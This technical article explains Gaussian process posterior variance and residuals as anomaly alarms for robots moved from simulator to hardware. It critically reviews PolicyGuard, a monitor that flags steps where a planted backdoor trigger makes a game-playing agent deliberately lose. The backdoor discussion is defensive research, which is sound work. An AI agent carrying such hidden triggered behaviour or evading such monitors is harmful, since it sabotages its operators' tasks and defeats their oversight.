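# Gaussian process uncertainty as an anomaly signal after sim-to-real transfer in robotics and autonomous driving

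## What is a Gaussian process's posterior uncertainty, and how is it used to flag anomalies?

A Gaussian process (GP) is a probability distribution over functions. It is used for regression, which means predicting a continuous quantity from some inputs. The user starts with a broad distribution over the functions that might link input to output, then conditions it on measurements. This gives a mean and a variance for every possible input. The mean serves as the prediction, and the variance describes how uncertain the prediction remains given the measurements. The appeal of GPs in robotics is mostly practical. In *Gaussian processes for dynamics learning in model predictive control*, Scampicchio, Arcari and colleagues (2025) credit GPs with strong predictions even from small data sets, and with producing an uncertainty estimate in the same calculation as the prediction.

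That variance could also serve as an anomaly signal, because it is low near the training data and high far from it. A high value during operation suggests that the machine is in a situation the training data did not cover. This is attractive for robots and cars whose controllers were developed in a simulator, because nobody can list in advance everything the simulator leaves out. But the GP's training data may also come from the simulator. Normal operation of the physical machine then differs somewhat from the training data and may cause frequent false alarms. How serious this problem is depends on exactly what the variance measures. The variance is easily confused with the size of the prediction error, which behaves quite differently when a model moves from simulator to hardware.

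### A distribution over functions

*Gaussian Processes for Machine Learning* (Rasmussen and Williams, 2006), the usual reference, defines a GP in its second chapter, *Regression*, as a collection of random variables, any finite number of which have a joint Gaussian distribution. The random variables are the function's values, one for each input, so the outputs at any ten inputs follow a ten-dimensional Gaussian. The mean function gives the centre of that distribution and is usually set to zero. Most of a GP's properties therefore depend on its kernel, which sets the distribution's shape by giving the covariance between the outputs at any two inputs.

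A common default is the squared-exponential kernel:

$$k(x,x')=\sigma_f^2\,\exp\!\left(-\frac{|x-x'|^2}{2\ell^2}\right)$$

The factor $\sigma_f^2$ is the prior variance, meaning the spread of plausible outputs before any data arrive. The length-scale $\ell$ is the distance over which correlation fades. Outputs whose inputs are one length-scale apart have a correlation of 0.61, which falls to 0.14 at two length-scales and 0.01 at three. A shorter length-scale therefore describes a function that varies more quickly. Measurements are noisy, so the model represents each measured output as the function's value plus a random error with variance $\sigma_n^2$.

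For a robot, the GP's input is typically the current state (such as joint angles and velocities) and the controller's action, and its output is what happens next. *Gaussian Processes for Data-Efficient Learning in Robotics and Control* (Deisenroth, Fox and Rasmussen, 2015) uses such a GP in PILCO, a method for learning a control policy (the rule that maps states to actions) from few trials. The GP maps state and action to a distribution over the change in state during one time step. The paper uses a distribution because many different functions fit a small set of observed transitions equally well. A deterministic model uses only one of these functions, and assigns full confidence to its long-range predictions even when they leave the range of the training data and become essentially arbitrary. A GP retains all the candidate functions and represents the differences between their predictions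 as variance.

### Conditioning on data

One way to picture the calculation is to draw an enormous number of functions from the prior, throw away those that disagree with the measurements, and look at the survivors. Their average is the posterior mean and their spread is the posterior variance. Nobody computes it that way, because Gaussian distributions allow a shortcut. Take two zero-mean Gaussian quantities, an unknown $f$ and a measurement $y$ with variance $V$, and let $c$ be the covariance between them. Learning $y$ moves the expected value of $f$ to $(c/V)\,y$ and lowers its variance by $c^2/V$. With $n$ training points the same two operations take matrix form:

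$$m(x_*)=k_*^\top\,(K+\sigma_n^2 I)^{-1}\,y$$

$$v(x_*)=k(x_*,x_*)-k_*^\top\,(K+\sigma_n^2 I)^{-1}\,k_*$$

Here $x_*$ is the new input, $K$ is the table of kernel values between all pairs of training inputs, $k_*$ lists the kernel values between the new input and each training input, and $y$ lists the training outputs.

The second formula gives the posterior variance at an input as the prior variance minus the reduction due to the training data. This reduction is never negative, so the posterior variance cannot exceed the prior variance. *Trustworthy Prediction with Gaussian Process Knowledge Scores* (Butler, Feng and colleagues, 2025) defines a score between 0 and 1 as the fraction of the prior variance that the data remove. A score near 1 means the training data tightly constrain the function's value at that input, while a score near 0 means the prediction relies mostly on the prior.

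The posterior variance $v$ measures the remaining uncertainty about the underlying function. A new measurement also contains noise, with variance $\sigma_n^2$, so its predictive variance is $v+\sigma_n^2$.

These two parts match a common distinction in machine learning between epistemic uncertainty, which more data would remove, and aleatoric uncertainty, which is randomness that more data would not remove. Suppose the prior variance is 1 and the noise variance is 0.01. After $n$ measurements at the same input, the posterior variance there is $0.01/(n+0.01)$, which is about 0.01 after one measurement and 0.0001 after a hundred. The predictive variance never drops below 0.01, however many measurements are taken.

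A standard GP assumes the same noise level everywhere, but the noise in a real machine's measurements may vary with the input. A single averaged noise level understates how unusual an error is where measurements are normally steady and overstates it where they are normally erratic. In *Dealing with Uncertainty in Contextual Anomaly Detection*, Bindini, Perini and colleagues (2025) fit a second GP to the logarithm of the noise's standard deviation, so that the expected scatter can vary with the input.

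The term "epistemic" can also be misleading here. The posterior variance measures uncertainty about which function is the true one, assuming that the kernel is right and that the same fixed function generates both the training data and any later data. It doesn't account for the possibility that the function has changed since training.

### One training point, worked through

The smallest possible example already shows the behaviour that matters later. Let the prior variance and the length-scale both be 1 and the noise variance 0.01. There is a single training point, at $x=0$, with output 1. The matrix $K+\sigma_n^2 I$ shrinks to the number 1.01, and the formulas become

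$$m(x)=\frac{e^{-x^2/2}}{1.01},\qquad v(x)=1-\frac{e^{-x^2}}{1.01}.$$

The table gives both at four inputs. The last column, used later, gives the standardised residual for a new measurement of 2. This residual is the gap between measured and predicted output, divided by the predictive standard deviation.

| Input $x$ | Posterior mean | Posterior variance | Standardised residual if the measured output is 2 |
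|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 7.2 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.64 | 1.7 |
| 3 | 0.01 | 0.9999 | 2.0 |
| 10 | 0.00 | 1.0000 | 2.0 |

The variance rises steeply between $x=0$ and $x=1$, and by $x=3$ it has nearly reached its maximum, the prior variance. This saturation is a general property of the squared-exponential kernel. Rasmussen and Williams point out in *Regression* that the error bars return to the prior standard deviation away from the data. An input at $x=10$ therefore gets practically the same score as one at $x=3$, even though it is more than three times as far from the nearest training data.

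In exact arithmetic, $v(10)$ is larger than $v(3)$, but only by about one part in ten thousand. Farther out, rounding makes the computed variance exactly 1 for every input beyond roughly six length-scales in double precision, or a little over four in single precision. The variance can therefore separate inputs close to the data from those that are not, and it can grade inputs within the first two or three length-scales, but it cannot rank distant ones.

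The kernel's length-scale determines how far an input must be from the training data to count as distant. With everything else as before, the posterior variance at $x=1$ is 0.11 for a length-scale of 3 and almost exactly 1 for a length-scale of 0.3. An alarm based on the variance will therefore work poorly if the kernel's measure of distance doesn't suit the machine.

### What happens when the output is wrong

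If the training output at $x=0$ changes from 1 to 2 and everything else stays the same, the posterior mean doubles. The posterior variance stays at 0.01, 0.64 and so on down the column, because the formula for $v$ contains no outputs. In *Regression*, Rasmussen and Williams call this a property of the Gaussian distribution. Shah, Wilson and Ghahramani (2014) call it "a somewhat disappointing feature" in *Student-t Processes as Alternatives to Gaussian Processes*.

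Suppose instead that the original model, trained on the output 1, is kept and a new measurement at $x=0$ is 2. The posterior variance at that input is 0.01, its minimum, so an alarm on the variance does not trigger. The predicted mean is 0.99 and the predictive standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.0099+0.01}=0.14$, so the standardised residual is about seven.

The problem gets a little worse if the engineer then adds the surprising measurement to the training set. With outputs of 1 and 2 at the same input and the same assumed noise, the posterior mean moves to 1.49 and the posterior variance falls from 0.0099 to 0.0050, even though the new mean is about five noise standard deviations from each measurement.

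All of this assumes fixed hyperparameters, meaning the prior variance, the length-scale and the noise variance. Engineers normally choose these by maximising the marginal likelihood, the probability that the model assigns to the training outputs, so those outputs do affect the posterior variance indirectly. In *Regression*, Rasmussen and Williams take a data set generated with a length-scale of 1 and a noise standard deviation of 0.1, then refit it with other length-scales. With a length-scale of 0.3, the best-fitting noise standard deviation drops to 0.00005 and the error bars grow rapidly between data points. With a length-scale of 3, the noise rises to 0.89 and the model treats most of the real variation as noise. Scampicchio and colleagues also warn that the optimisation problem is non-convex and can return unreliable results that depend on where the search started. But if a monitor's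 hyperparameters are frozen after training, new outputs cannot affect its variance.

Shah and colleagues offer a model in which the outputs do count. In a Student-t process, a heavier-tailed relative of the GP, the posterior covariance equals the GP's multiplied by

$$\frac{\nu+\beta-2}{\nu+n-2},$$

where $\nu$ controls how heavy the tails are, $n$ is the number of training points, and $\beta$ measures how large the training outputs are compared with what the kernel predicts. In the example above, with $\nu=5$, a training output of 1 leaves the variance almost unchanged (a factor of 0.998), while an output of 2 multiplies it by 1.74. This helps less with anomalies than one might hope. The factor is the same at every input, so it cannot point to one bad moment, and it depends on the training outputs, not on the new measurement under examination.

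### Two alarms

"GP uncertainty" can refer to two different signals. An alarm on the posterior variance needs only the input, so it is available before the outcome is known. In *PolicyGuard*, Guo and Huang (2026) use this kind of signal to look for tampered behaviour in game-playing agents. An alarm on the standardised residual compares the outcome with the prediction, so it is available only after the outcome is known. Butler and colleagues give the usual rule, which flags any measurement more than three standard deviations from the prediction. Under a Gaussian model, fewer than 0.3 per cent of normal measurements should fall that far away. Bindini and colleagues cite two standard deviations as a typical threshold in medical statistics.

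The posterior variance and the residual respond to different changes. An input shift exposes the machine to new states and actions but leaves the relation between input and output unchanged. In a dynamics shift, the same state and action lead to a different result, as when a robot arm picks up a load heavier than any in the training data. The posterior variance responds only to an input shift, while the residual can respond to either. A dynamics shift often causes an input shift a moment later. The overloaded arm, for example, sags into positions it did not visit before, and the variance may then rise because of those positions, not the load itself.

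An input shift triggers the residual only if the outputs in the new region are more extreme than the prior allows for, because the residual divides the error by the predictive standard deviation, which is large far from the data. In the last column of the table, a measured output of 2 scores 7.2 at $x=0$ but only 2.0 at $x=10$, where a three-standard-deviation rule accepts anything between about −3 and 3. A real fault in that region can therefore pass unnoticed. Butler and colleagues likewise note that inflating the predictive variance away from the data increases the share of anomalies that the detector misses.

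Butler and colleagues address this by letting the model abstain. The detector first checks the knowledge score, labels the case "unknown" if the score is too low, and applies the residual test only to the rest. They tried it on synthetic data with 50 training points and 1,000 test points, some of which lay outside the training range, and the residual test became considerably more accurate on the points that remained. This is a modest result, since a detector is expected to do better on easier cases. Their more useful contribution is to interpret high posterior variance as a sign that the model should not be used to judge the case, whereas a variance alarm treats it as evidence that something is wrong. When a simulator-trained model runs on a new machine, these two interpretations quickly lead to different conclusions.

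Bindini and colleagues illustrate the difference with an example from outside robotics. They simulate girls' heights from the World Health Organization's growth curves, with far more young children than older ones in the training data. A detector that looks for rare combinations of age and height flags older girls because there are few of them, and it misses children who are much too tall or too short for their age. A detector that predicts height from age and examines the error avoids both mistakes. Posterior variance would do worse than the first detector on this task, because the GP's only input is age and the variance doesn't depend on the child's height.

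Their benchmark illustrates a similar point by design. They randomly select cases from five public data sets and shift the output by 0.1 to 0.5 of its full range, leaving the inputs unchanged. An alarm based on a fixed GP's posterior variance could do no better than chance on these anomalies, because the faulty and normal cases have the same distribution of inputs.

### From the simulator to the machine

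Sim-to-real transfer means taking a policy or model trained in a simulator and deploying it on a physical machine. Deisenroth and colleagues observe that reinforcement learning (learning a policy by trial and error from rewards) can take thousands of trials even on fairly simple problems, which is impractical on hardware that wears out and needs resetting. A simulator can supply those trials without using the hardware, but its equations rely on estimated parameters. Scampicchio and colleagues note that the standard equations for a robot arm also leave out contact with the surroundings, errors in the assumed moments of inertia and centres of mass, and gradual change from mechanical stress.

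*Regression*, by Rasmussen and Williams, reports a measured example of such a gap. The task was to predict the torque at one joint of a seven-jointed SARCOS robot arm from the joints' positions, velocities and accelerations, using 44,484 recorded examples for training and 4,449 for testing. On a scale where always guessing the average scores about 1, a rigid-body physics model had an error of 0.104, compared with 0.075 for linear regression and 0.011 for the GP. The arm is hydraulic, light and somewhat flexible, which violates the physics model's assumptions. The comparison is a bit unfair because the physics model's parameters came from a larger data set, not this training set, and Rasmussen and Williams say that refitting them might well put it ahead of linear regression. Still, the physics model described this arm rather badly, and many simulators use the same textbook mechanics.

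After transfer, both kinds of shift are likely to be present at once, even when the machine is working normally. They may come from sensors, hidden states, changing dynamics or physical limits.

### Three populations, and three meanings of "reliable"

Judging an alarm after transfer requires distinguishing three kinds of operation: nominal (normal, fault-free) operation in the simulator, nominal operation on the real machine, and anomalous operation on the real machine. The GP is trained on simulator data but is used to separate anomalous from nominal operation on the real machine, possibly without training examples of either.

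An alarm's detection rate is the share of anomalies that it flags, and its false-alarm rate is the share of nominal cases that it flags. Both rates depend on where the engineer sets the threshold, and both must be given per unit, such as per step or per episode. If an alarm has a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent per step and an episode lasts 500 steps, more than 99 per cent of nominal episodes will contain at least one false alarm, assuming the steps are independent. In practice, false alarms tend to come in bursts, so the true figure would be lower.

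The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) does not depend on a choice of threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen anomaly scores higher than a randomly chosen nominal case. For example, if nominal cases score 1, 2 and 4 and anomalies score 3 and 5, the anomaly scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83. Random scoring gives an AUROC of about 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.

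"Reliable" can mean at least three things here. Ordering means that anomalies score higher than real nominal operation, which AUROC measures. Threshold validity means that a threshold set in advance produces the intended false-alarm rate. Coverage means that the model's intervals contain the truth at the stated rate, so that 95 per cent intervals contain 95 per cent of measurements. One of these properties can still hold after transfer when another fails.

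The earlier one-point GP can illustrate this. Suppose a sensor reading stays within 0.3 of zero during nominal operation in the simulator. The real sensor has an offset, so its nominal readings fall between 0.5 and 0.7, and faults produce readings between 1.2 and 1.5.

| Population | Input range | Posterior variance |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated nominal | −0.3 to 0.3 | 0.01 to 0.10 |
| Real nominal | 0.5 to 0.7 | 0.23 to 0.39 |
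| Real anomalous | 1.2 to 1.5 | 0.77 to 0.90 |

An engineer who has only the simulator would reasonably set the threshold at 0.10, which produces no false alarms there. On the real machine, the same threshold flags every nominal step. Every fault still scores above every nominal reading, so the AUROC is 1. A threshold of 0.5 would separate the two without error, but the simulated data gives no basis for choosing it.

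Comparing real anomalies with *simulated* nominal operation can mislead, because it mostly measures whether the detector can distinguish the real robot from the simulator. With the same numbers, the AUROC is again 1, but it would also be 1 if ordinary steps on the real robot were labeled as anomalies, since they also score higher than the simulated steps.

A GP's intervals can have poor coverage even when its residuals still rank faults above nominal steps. At $x=0$ the GP's 95 per cent interval is 0.99 plus or minus 0.28. Suppose the true value is 0.99 and the real sensor's noise has a standard deviation of 0.3, three times the simulated sensor's 0.1, which the model assumes. The interval then contains only about 64 per cent of nominal measurements, and the three-standard-deviation rule, which should fire on fewer than 0.3 per cent of nominal steps, fires on about 16 per cent. But a fault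 that adds 2 to the output produces a standardized residual of around 14, so ranking steps by residual still separates faults from nominal steps almost perfectly.

A GP's intervals can also have correct coverage when its posterior variance cannot distinguish faults from nominal operation. For example, all real operation, nominal and faulty, might lie more than six length-scales from the training point. The GP would then predict a mean of 0 and a predictive variance of 1.01 everywhere in that region. If the outputs there happen to follow that distribution, 95 per cent of them will fall inside the 95 per cent intervals. But the posterior variance is 1 for every nominal step and every fault, so its AUROC is 0.5.

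## What has been shown in simulation, and what does the proof assume?

Guo and Huang designed PolicyGuard to flag the individual time steps at which a backdoor takes over a running agent. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that an attacker plants by interfering with the agent's training, and it appears only in response to a chosen signal, the trigger. The agent otherwise acts normally, so ordinary testing doesn't reveal the backdoor. PolicyGuard receives only the states and the agent's actions, not the agent's internals, and it has no examples of triggered behaviour to learn from.

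The method fits a model to normal play and scores departures from it, whatever their cause, so the results are evidence about the variance alarm more generally, not just about detecting sabotage. But the anomalies are rather conspicuous. A triggered agent abruptly starts playing to lose and continues until the game ends, whereas a worn gearbox may degrade a robot's behaviour over weeks.

### From game episodes to a variance

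Guo, Wu and colleagues introduced the underlying model in *EDGE* (2021) to explain agents' decisions, not to detect anomalies. They wanted to know which moments of a game decided its outcome, so the model takes a complete episode, predicts the final reward, and gives each time step a weight in that prediction.

A recurrent neural network processes the episode one step at a time. After step $t$, it produces a vector $h_t$ that summarizes all states and actions so far. A small additional network converts the final summary into a second vector, $e$, which describes the whole episode. The GP takes these vectors as input instead of the raw states, so EDGE has a deep kernel, and distance from the training data is measured between learned summaries. If the network gives an abnormal history the same summary as a normal one, the GP cannot distinguish them.

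The GP itself is a weighted sum of two simpler ones:

$$f=\alpha_{\text{step}}\,f_{\text{step}}+\alpha_{\text{ep}}\,f_{\text{ep}}$$

The first component correlates time steps with similar summaries $h_t$, and the second correlates time steps that belong to similar episodes. Each step then has a value $f_t$, and a linear formula combines these values into the final reward:

$$y=\sum_{t=1}^{T} w_t\,f_t+\varepsilon$$

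The weights $w_t$ are the explanation that EDGE was built to produce, and $\varepsilon$ is noise. For games that end in a win or a loss, a classifier replaces the last formula. According to the supplement to *EDGE*, the model predicted the winner correctly in 99.9 per cent of held-out Pong episodes and 99.2 per cent of episodes of You-Shall-Not-Pass, a contest between two simulated humanoids. These figures measure the accuracy of the GP's predictions but don't show whether its variance is reliable. Guo and colleagues list access to uncertainty as an advantage of GPs, but they focused mainly on the explanations.

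The GP predicts the final reward, which is unknown until the game ends, so a monitor cannot compute a residual between prediction and outcome during the episode. Until then, the posterior variance is the only signal available, and it measures uncertainty about how much the current step contributes to the final reward. A GP trained to predict the next state, like the one in PILCO, would provide a residual one step later.

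The recurrent network recovers a little of what is lost. Because $h_t$ summarises a history, a change in dynamics can appear as an unusual sequence of states and actions, even if each state looks ordinary by itself. But the variance rises only if the network, which is trained to predict rewards, has kept the relevant detail in $h_t$.

### Inducing points and borrowed endings

Guo and Huang use 20,000 episodes of up to 200 steps each, which gives up to four million inputs. A standard GP's kernel table for that many inputs would take about 128 terabytes in double precision. EDGE avoids this with inducing points, a small set of summary points learned during training that stand in for the full data. The supplement to *EDGE* lists 100 inducing points for Pong and 600 for the games in MuJoCo, a physics simulator, and PolicyGuard's settings include both numbers.

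With inducing points $Z$, the posterior variance at a summary $h$ becomes

$$v(h)=k(h,h)-k_h^\top K_{ZZ}^{-1}k_h+k_h^\top K_{ZZ}^{-1}\,\Sigma\,K_{ZZ}^{-1}k_h$$

Here $k_h$ lists the kernel values between $h$ and each inducing point, $K_{ZZ}$ is the table of kernel values among the inducing points, and $\Sigma$ is the variational covariance, the model's learned uncertainty about the function at those points. The first two terms give the variance that would remain if the function's values at the inducing points were known exactly. The third adds back the uncertainty about those values. Exactly at an inducing point, the first two terms cancel and only that point's entry in $\Sigma$ is left. Far from all of them, $k_h$ is close to zero and the variance returns to the prior variance. (EDGE's code has an optional approximation that drops the first two terms, which would make the variance fall towards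 zero far away and ruin it as an alarm.)

EDGE needs a finished episode because the vector $e$ depends on the last step. PolicyGuard has to give a score before the episode ends, so Guo and Huang take the missing steps from a set of reference trajectories from clean play. They join the observed steps 1 to $t$ to steps $t+1$ to $T$ of each reference, and each resulting pseudo-trajectory gives its own variance for step $t$. They tried 16 to 256 references, and detection became noticeably worse below 64.

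The recurrent network runs only forwards in time, so $h_t$ is the same in every pseudo-trajectory. The variances differ only because different endings produce different vectors $e$. In effect, the procedure averages over guesses about how the episode might continue. Many of these continuations will be physically impossible, because a ball or a leg jumps across the scene between steps. These jumps may not affect normal and triggered steps equally.

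The final score is the interquartile mean of these variances, which is the average of the middle half. Suppose eight pseudo-trajectories give 0.02, 0.03, 0.03, 0.04, 0.04, 0.05, 0.06 and 0.90. Dropping the lowest two and the highest two leaves an average of 0.04, while the 0.90 would raise the ordinary mean to 0.15.

### Results on seven games

Guo and Huang tested PolicyGuard on three Atari games (Pong, Breakout and Space Invaders) and four two-player MuJoCo games (Run-To-Goal with ants, Run-To-Goal with humanoids, You-Shall-Not-Pass and Sumo). In the Atari games, the trigger is a small patch of pixels in a corner of the screen, and in the MuJoCo games it is a sequence of moves by the opponent.

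Guo and Huang tested detection on 10,000 state-action pairs, drawn evenly from benign and backdoored policies that were not used to train the GP. For triggered behaviour, they kept only the first four steps after the trigger. They had observed that an agent usually needs at least seven bad steps in a row to fail at an Atari game and ten in MuJoCo, so an alarm within four steps would leave time to intervene. This is also a harder test than scoring the whole collapse.

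The experiments include two versions of every attack. In the usual version, the attacker trains the backdoor into the agent's neural network. In the "hard-coded" version, an ordinary if-statement switches the agent to a separate losing policy when the trigger appears. The table gives the average AUROC per step.

| Method | Pixel trigger | Opponent trigger | Pixel trigger, hard-coded | Opponent trigger, hard-coded |
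|---|---|---|---|---|
| PolicyGuard | 0.856 | 0.859 | 0.868 | 0.878 |
| STRIP | 0.900 | – | 0.482 | – |
| SCALE-UP | 0.841 | – | 0.476 | – |
| SHINE | 0.819 | 0.796 | 0.826 | 0.810 |
| Neural Cleanse | 0.714 | – | 0.500 | – |
| PolicyCleanse | – | 0.718 | – | 0.503 |

The other five methods are earlier backdoor defences, some of which Guo and Huang adapted to this task. The hard-coded result for Neural Cleanse comes from B3D, a variant that needs no access to the network. STRIP beats PolicyGuard on trained-in pixel triggers, but it needs the agent's action probabilities, whereas PolicyGuard needs only the chosen actions. SHINE needs the complete episode, so it cannot raise an alarm in time. Most of these methods do no better than chance on hard-coded backdoors because there is no trained-in backdoor for them to find, but this does not affect a detector that looks only at behaviour.

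An AUROC of 0.856 means that the triggered step scores lower than the benign one in about one of every seven pairs, so the signal is real but doesn't separate the two cleanly. The averages also hide some variation between games. PolicyGuard scores 0.896 on You-Shall-Not-Pass but only 0.766 on Run-To-Goal with ants, slightly behind SHINE's 0.781. In a separate test on the same ants game, Guo and Huang varied the length of the opponent's trigger from 5 to 20 steps and report AUROCs above 0.85 throughout, which is hard to reconcile with the 0.766.

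It is also unclear how much the GP contributes to the results. None of the comparison methods uses the same recurrent network and simply measures the distance from a step's summary to the nearest summary of normal play. Such a baseline might do about as well, which would mean that the results come mostly from the network.

The noise test is the most relevant to physical machines. Guo and Huang added random noise to each state and found that PolicyGuard still worked at magnitudes below 0.2, but its performance dropped significantly beyond that. It held up better on Pong and Breakout than on the two MuJoCo games in the test. Guo and Huang suspect that the image-processing network used for Atari is less sensitive to small disturbances than the plain network used for MuJoCo. If they are right, noise would probably be a problem on robots too, since a vector of joint positions and velocities is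 much closer to MuJoCo's input than to a video frame.

Guo and Huang also report that attackers who knew about the detector failed to evade it in the games tested.

All these results compare triggered and benign steps in the same simulator. The test policies were new to the GP, but they ran with the same physics, sensors and rendering as its training data. The experiments cover only one of the three populations that matter after transfer, simulated nominal operation.

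### From steps to episodes

Guo and Huang tested PolicyGuard at a fixed threshold against one further pixel-trigger attack. It detected 75 per cent of triggered steps in Pong and 80 per cent in Breakout, with false-alarm rates of 0.101 and 0.097 per step. The lay summary in the conference record nevertheless describes the method as "rarely raising false alarms".

At a false-alarm rate of 0.10 per step, a normal episode of 200 steps produces 20 false alarms on average. A robot whose controller runs at 50 Hz would average five per second, or 18,000 an hour. These averages hold whether or not the alarms are independent. If they were independent, the probability of a normal episode having no false alarms would be $0.9^{200}$, or about one in 1.4 billion. That probability would be higher if the alarms came in bursts.

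For 99 per cent of 200-step episodes to have no false alarms, the false-alarm rate per step would have to be about 0.00005, again assuming independence. That is about 2,000 times lower than the reported rate, and an AUROC of 0.86 is a poor guide to how many triggered steps PolicyGuard would still catch at such a strict threshold.

An engineer might instead keep the threshold and require four flagged steps in a row. If steps were independent, the monitor would, at Pong's rates, raise a false alarm in just under 2 per cent of normal episodes. But it would catch only 32 per cent of attacks within four steps and 56 per cent within seven, by which time the game may be lost. The true trade-off is probably worse, because neighbouring steps share almost all of their history, so a normal situation that is wrongly flagged at one step will often be flagged at the next three as well.

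Half the pairs in the test data came from backdoored policies, but anomalies could be much rarer on a real machine. If only one step in a thousand were anomalous, fewer than one alarm in a hundred would be genuine.

With these numbers, the signal could not serve as an emergency stop, but a slower system could still use it, for example, to decide which recordings a person should review.

### A bound on the variance near the data

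Guo and Huang support their experiments with theory, which might in principle carry over to settings they didn't test. One theorem gives an upper bound on the variance where training data are plentiful. Lederer, Umlauft and Hirche (2019) proved the original version in *Posterior Variance Analysis of Gaussian Processes with Application to Average Learning Curves*.

Their argument starts from the fact that extra training data can never raise the posterior variance. One can therefore ignore all training points except the $n$ that lie within some distance $\rho$ of the input, and still have a valid upper bound. The next step is to treat all $n$ points as if they were exactly $\rho$ away, which is pessimistic but simple. For a kernel that depends only on distance and decreases with it, the result is

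$$v(x)\le k(0)-\frac{k(\rho)^2}{k(0)+\sigma_n^2/n}$$

where $k(0)$ is the prior variance. Guo and Huang use a more general version, for any kernel whose values cannot change faster than a fixed rate.

With the kernel from the earlier worked example (prior variance and length-scale of 1) and a noise variance of 0.01, ten training points within a distance of 0.1 of a test point guarantee a variance of at most 0.011 there. If the ten points are up to 1 away, this upper bound rises to 0.63. If they are up to 3 away, it is 0.9999, so close to the prior variance that the bound is practically uninformative.

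Lederer and colleagues also show that, as the data set grows, the variance at an input goes to zero if the radius can shrink towards zero while the number of training points inside it keeps growing. This happens almost surely if the training distribution has positive density all around the input. Even a dense line of points through the input is enough.

That last remark matters a great deal for PolicyGuard because it uses so many dimensions. In $d$ dimensions, halving the radius while keeping the same number of points inside takes about $2^d$ times as much data. In the supplement to *EDGE*, the summaries have 4 or 8 dimensions, so the factor is 16 or 256. PolicyGuard uses 128 dimensions for the MuJoCo games and 256 for Atari, and even for 128 the factor is more than $10^{38}$. The bound can be useful there only if normal play stays close to a surface of much lower dimension, which may well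 be true but is an additional assumption.

Rare situations are slower to learn too. Lederer and colleagues tried a training distribution whose density drops to zero at the test input. For the squared-exponential kernel, reducing their guaranteed variance tenfold takes about 100 times as much data, compared with about 32 times for uniformly distributed data.

The theorem only bounds the variance from above, so it can show that familiar inputs get low anomaly scores but not that anomalies get high ones. For an input with no training data nearby, the bound is uninformative, and the true variance may be high or may have fallen. With the squared-exponential kernel, functions are so smooth that enough data on one interval eventually determine them everywhere, so the variance can fall even far from the data, although noise makes this extremely slow.

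The theorem may not help with a real machine's normal operation either. If a sensor offset shifts the real readings far from any the simulator produces, running the simulator longer adds no points near them.

The theorem's assumptions also don't match the model. Lederer and colleagues assume a standard GP and a noisy measurement of the function at every training input. PolicyGuard uses inducing points and measures only the final reward, never the value of an individual step. For example, an episode might have two steps whose values are independent, each with a prior variance of 1, and a reward equal to their sum. Replaying this episode a million times would determine the sum almost perfectly, but the variance of each step's value would never fall below 0.5. Episodes that combine steps in different ways can separate the contributions, and 20,000 of them probably do so to some extent, but the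 theorem doesn't cover that process.

### The detection theorem

Under the second theorem, a triggered step has a higher expected score than a benign step, which is the property a detector needs. Guo and Huang assume that the GP's training data come from a clean environment and that the inducing points represent clean behaviour. They also assume that a triggered step's summary is farther from its nearest inducing point than a benign step's summary is, by some margin $\delta$.

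The distance assumption, that a trained network places triggered steps farther from the inducing points than benign ones, is already most of the conclusion. It has to be tested empirically, and Guo and Huang offer a t-SNE plot in which the triggered steps appear apart from the benign steps and inducing points. The t-SNE method reduces many dimensions to two and preserves neighbourhoods much better than distances between groups, so the plot is decent evidence that the triggered steps are separate but poor evidence of how far away they are.

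The remaining step of the proof, from greater distance to higher variance, contains two errors. The first is to infer that a triggered summary is farther than a benign one from every inducing point, which doesn't follow from the assumption about the nearest one. Suppose the inducing points lie at 0 and 10 on a line, with a benign summary at 0 and a triggered summary at 5. The nearest distances are 0 and 5, so the assumption holds, but the triggered summary is closer to the inducing point at 10.

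Even under the stronger claim, which makes every kernel value in $k_h$ smaller for the triggered step, the proof has a gap. It wrongly infers from the positive definiteness of $K_{ZZ}^{-1}$ that the reduction in variance, $k_h^\top K_{ZZ}^{-1}k_h$, must be smaller too. Positive definiteness only means that this expression is positive for every nonzero vector, not that it shrinks when the vector's entries do.

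Two inducing points are enough for a counterexample. Let the correlation between them be 0.9, the prior variance 1, and the variational covariance $\Sigma$ zero. For kernel values $a$ and $b$, the reduction in variance is

$$\frac{a^2+b^2-1.8\,ab}{0.19}=\frac{(a+b)^2}{3.8}+\frac{(a-b)^2}{0.2}$$

| Step | Kernel values | Sum term | Difference term | Posterior variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | 0.81, 0.81 | 0.69 | 0 | 0.31 |
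| Triggered | 0.80, 0.55 | 0.48 | 0.31 | 0.21 |

The triggered step has smaller kernel values than the other step for both inducing points, yet its variance is lower. An alarm based on variance would wrongly rank the triggered step as less anomalous.

These kernel values correspond to actual positions. Measured in length-scales, the two inducing points are 0.46 apart. The benign summary is 0.65 from each of them, while the triggered summary is 0.67 from one and 1.09 from the other. Each summary forms a valid triangle with the inducing points, so all four points fit in a plane, and the distance assumption holds with a margin of 0.018. The benign summary lies off to the side of the inducing points, while the triggered summary lies roughly on the line through them. Two neighbouring points give both the function's level and its slope along that line, so the GP can extrapolate better along the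 line than to the side of it.

Restoring $\Sigma$ doesn't necessarily help. If $\Sigma$ equals half of $K_{ZZ}$, for instance, the variance is still higher for the benign step (0.65) than for the triggered one (0.60).

The proof's argument works with a single inducing point, provided training has reduced the uncertainty there, and it works for the first two terms of the variance if the inducing points are uncorrelated. Neither case is likely when 100 or 600 points cover the same body of normal play. A correct theorem would have to require a sufficiently large distance, not just any positive margin. The triggered variance is at least $1-M\kappa^2/\lambda$, where $M$ is the number of inducing points, $\kappa$ is the largest kernel value between the triggered summary and any of them, and $\lambda$ is the smallest eigenvalue of $K_{ZZ}$. In the two-point example, $\lambda$ is 0.1, so a triggered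 summary more than about 2.1 length-scales from both points has a variance of at least 0.8. With hundreds of overlapping inducing points, $\lambda$ can be tiny, which increases the required distance.

The error does not affect the experimental results. PolicyGuard usually scores triggered steps higher in these seven games, quite possibly because they are far enough away for the ordering to hold. But the theorem is not an independent reason to expect the same result elsewhere.

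Even a repaired theorem would not cover normal operation on the real machine, because the theorem assumes that benign steps come from the same clean environment as the GP's training data. If normal real-world steps lie farther from the inducing points than the anomalies do, then by the same reasoning, normal operation would get higher scores than the anomalies.

### The stated limitations

PolicyGuard needs a clean environment in which to record its training data and reference trajectories. Guo and Huang acknowledge that this may not be feasible if the place of deployment differs significantly from the test environment. They also note that the method only detects, so someone else has to decide what the agent should do after an alarm.

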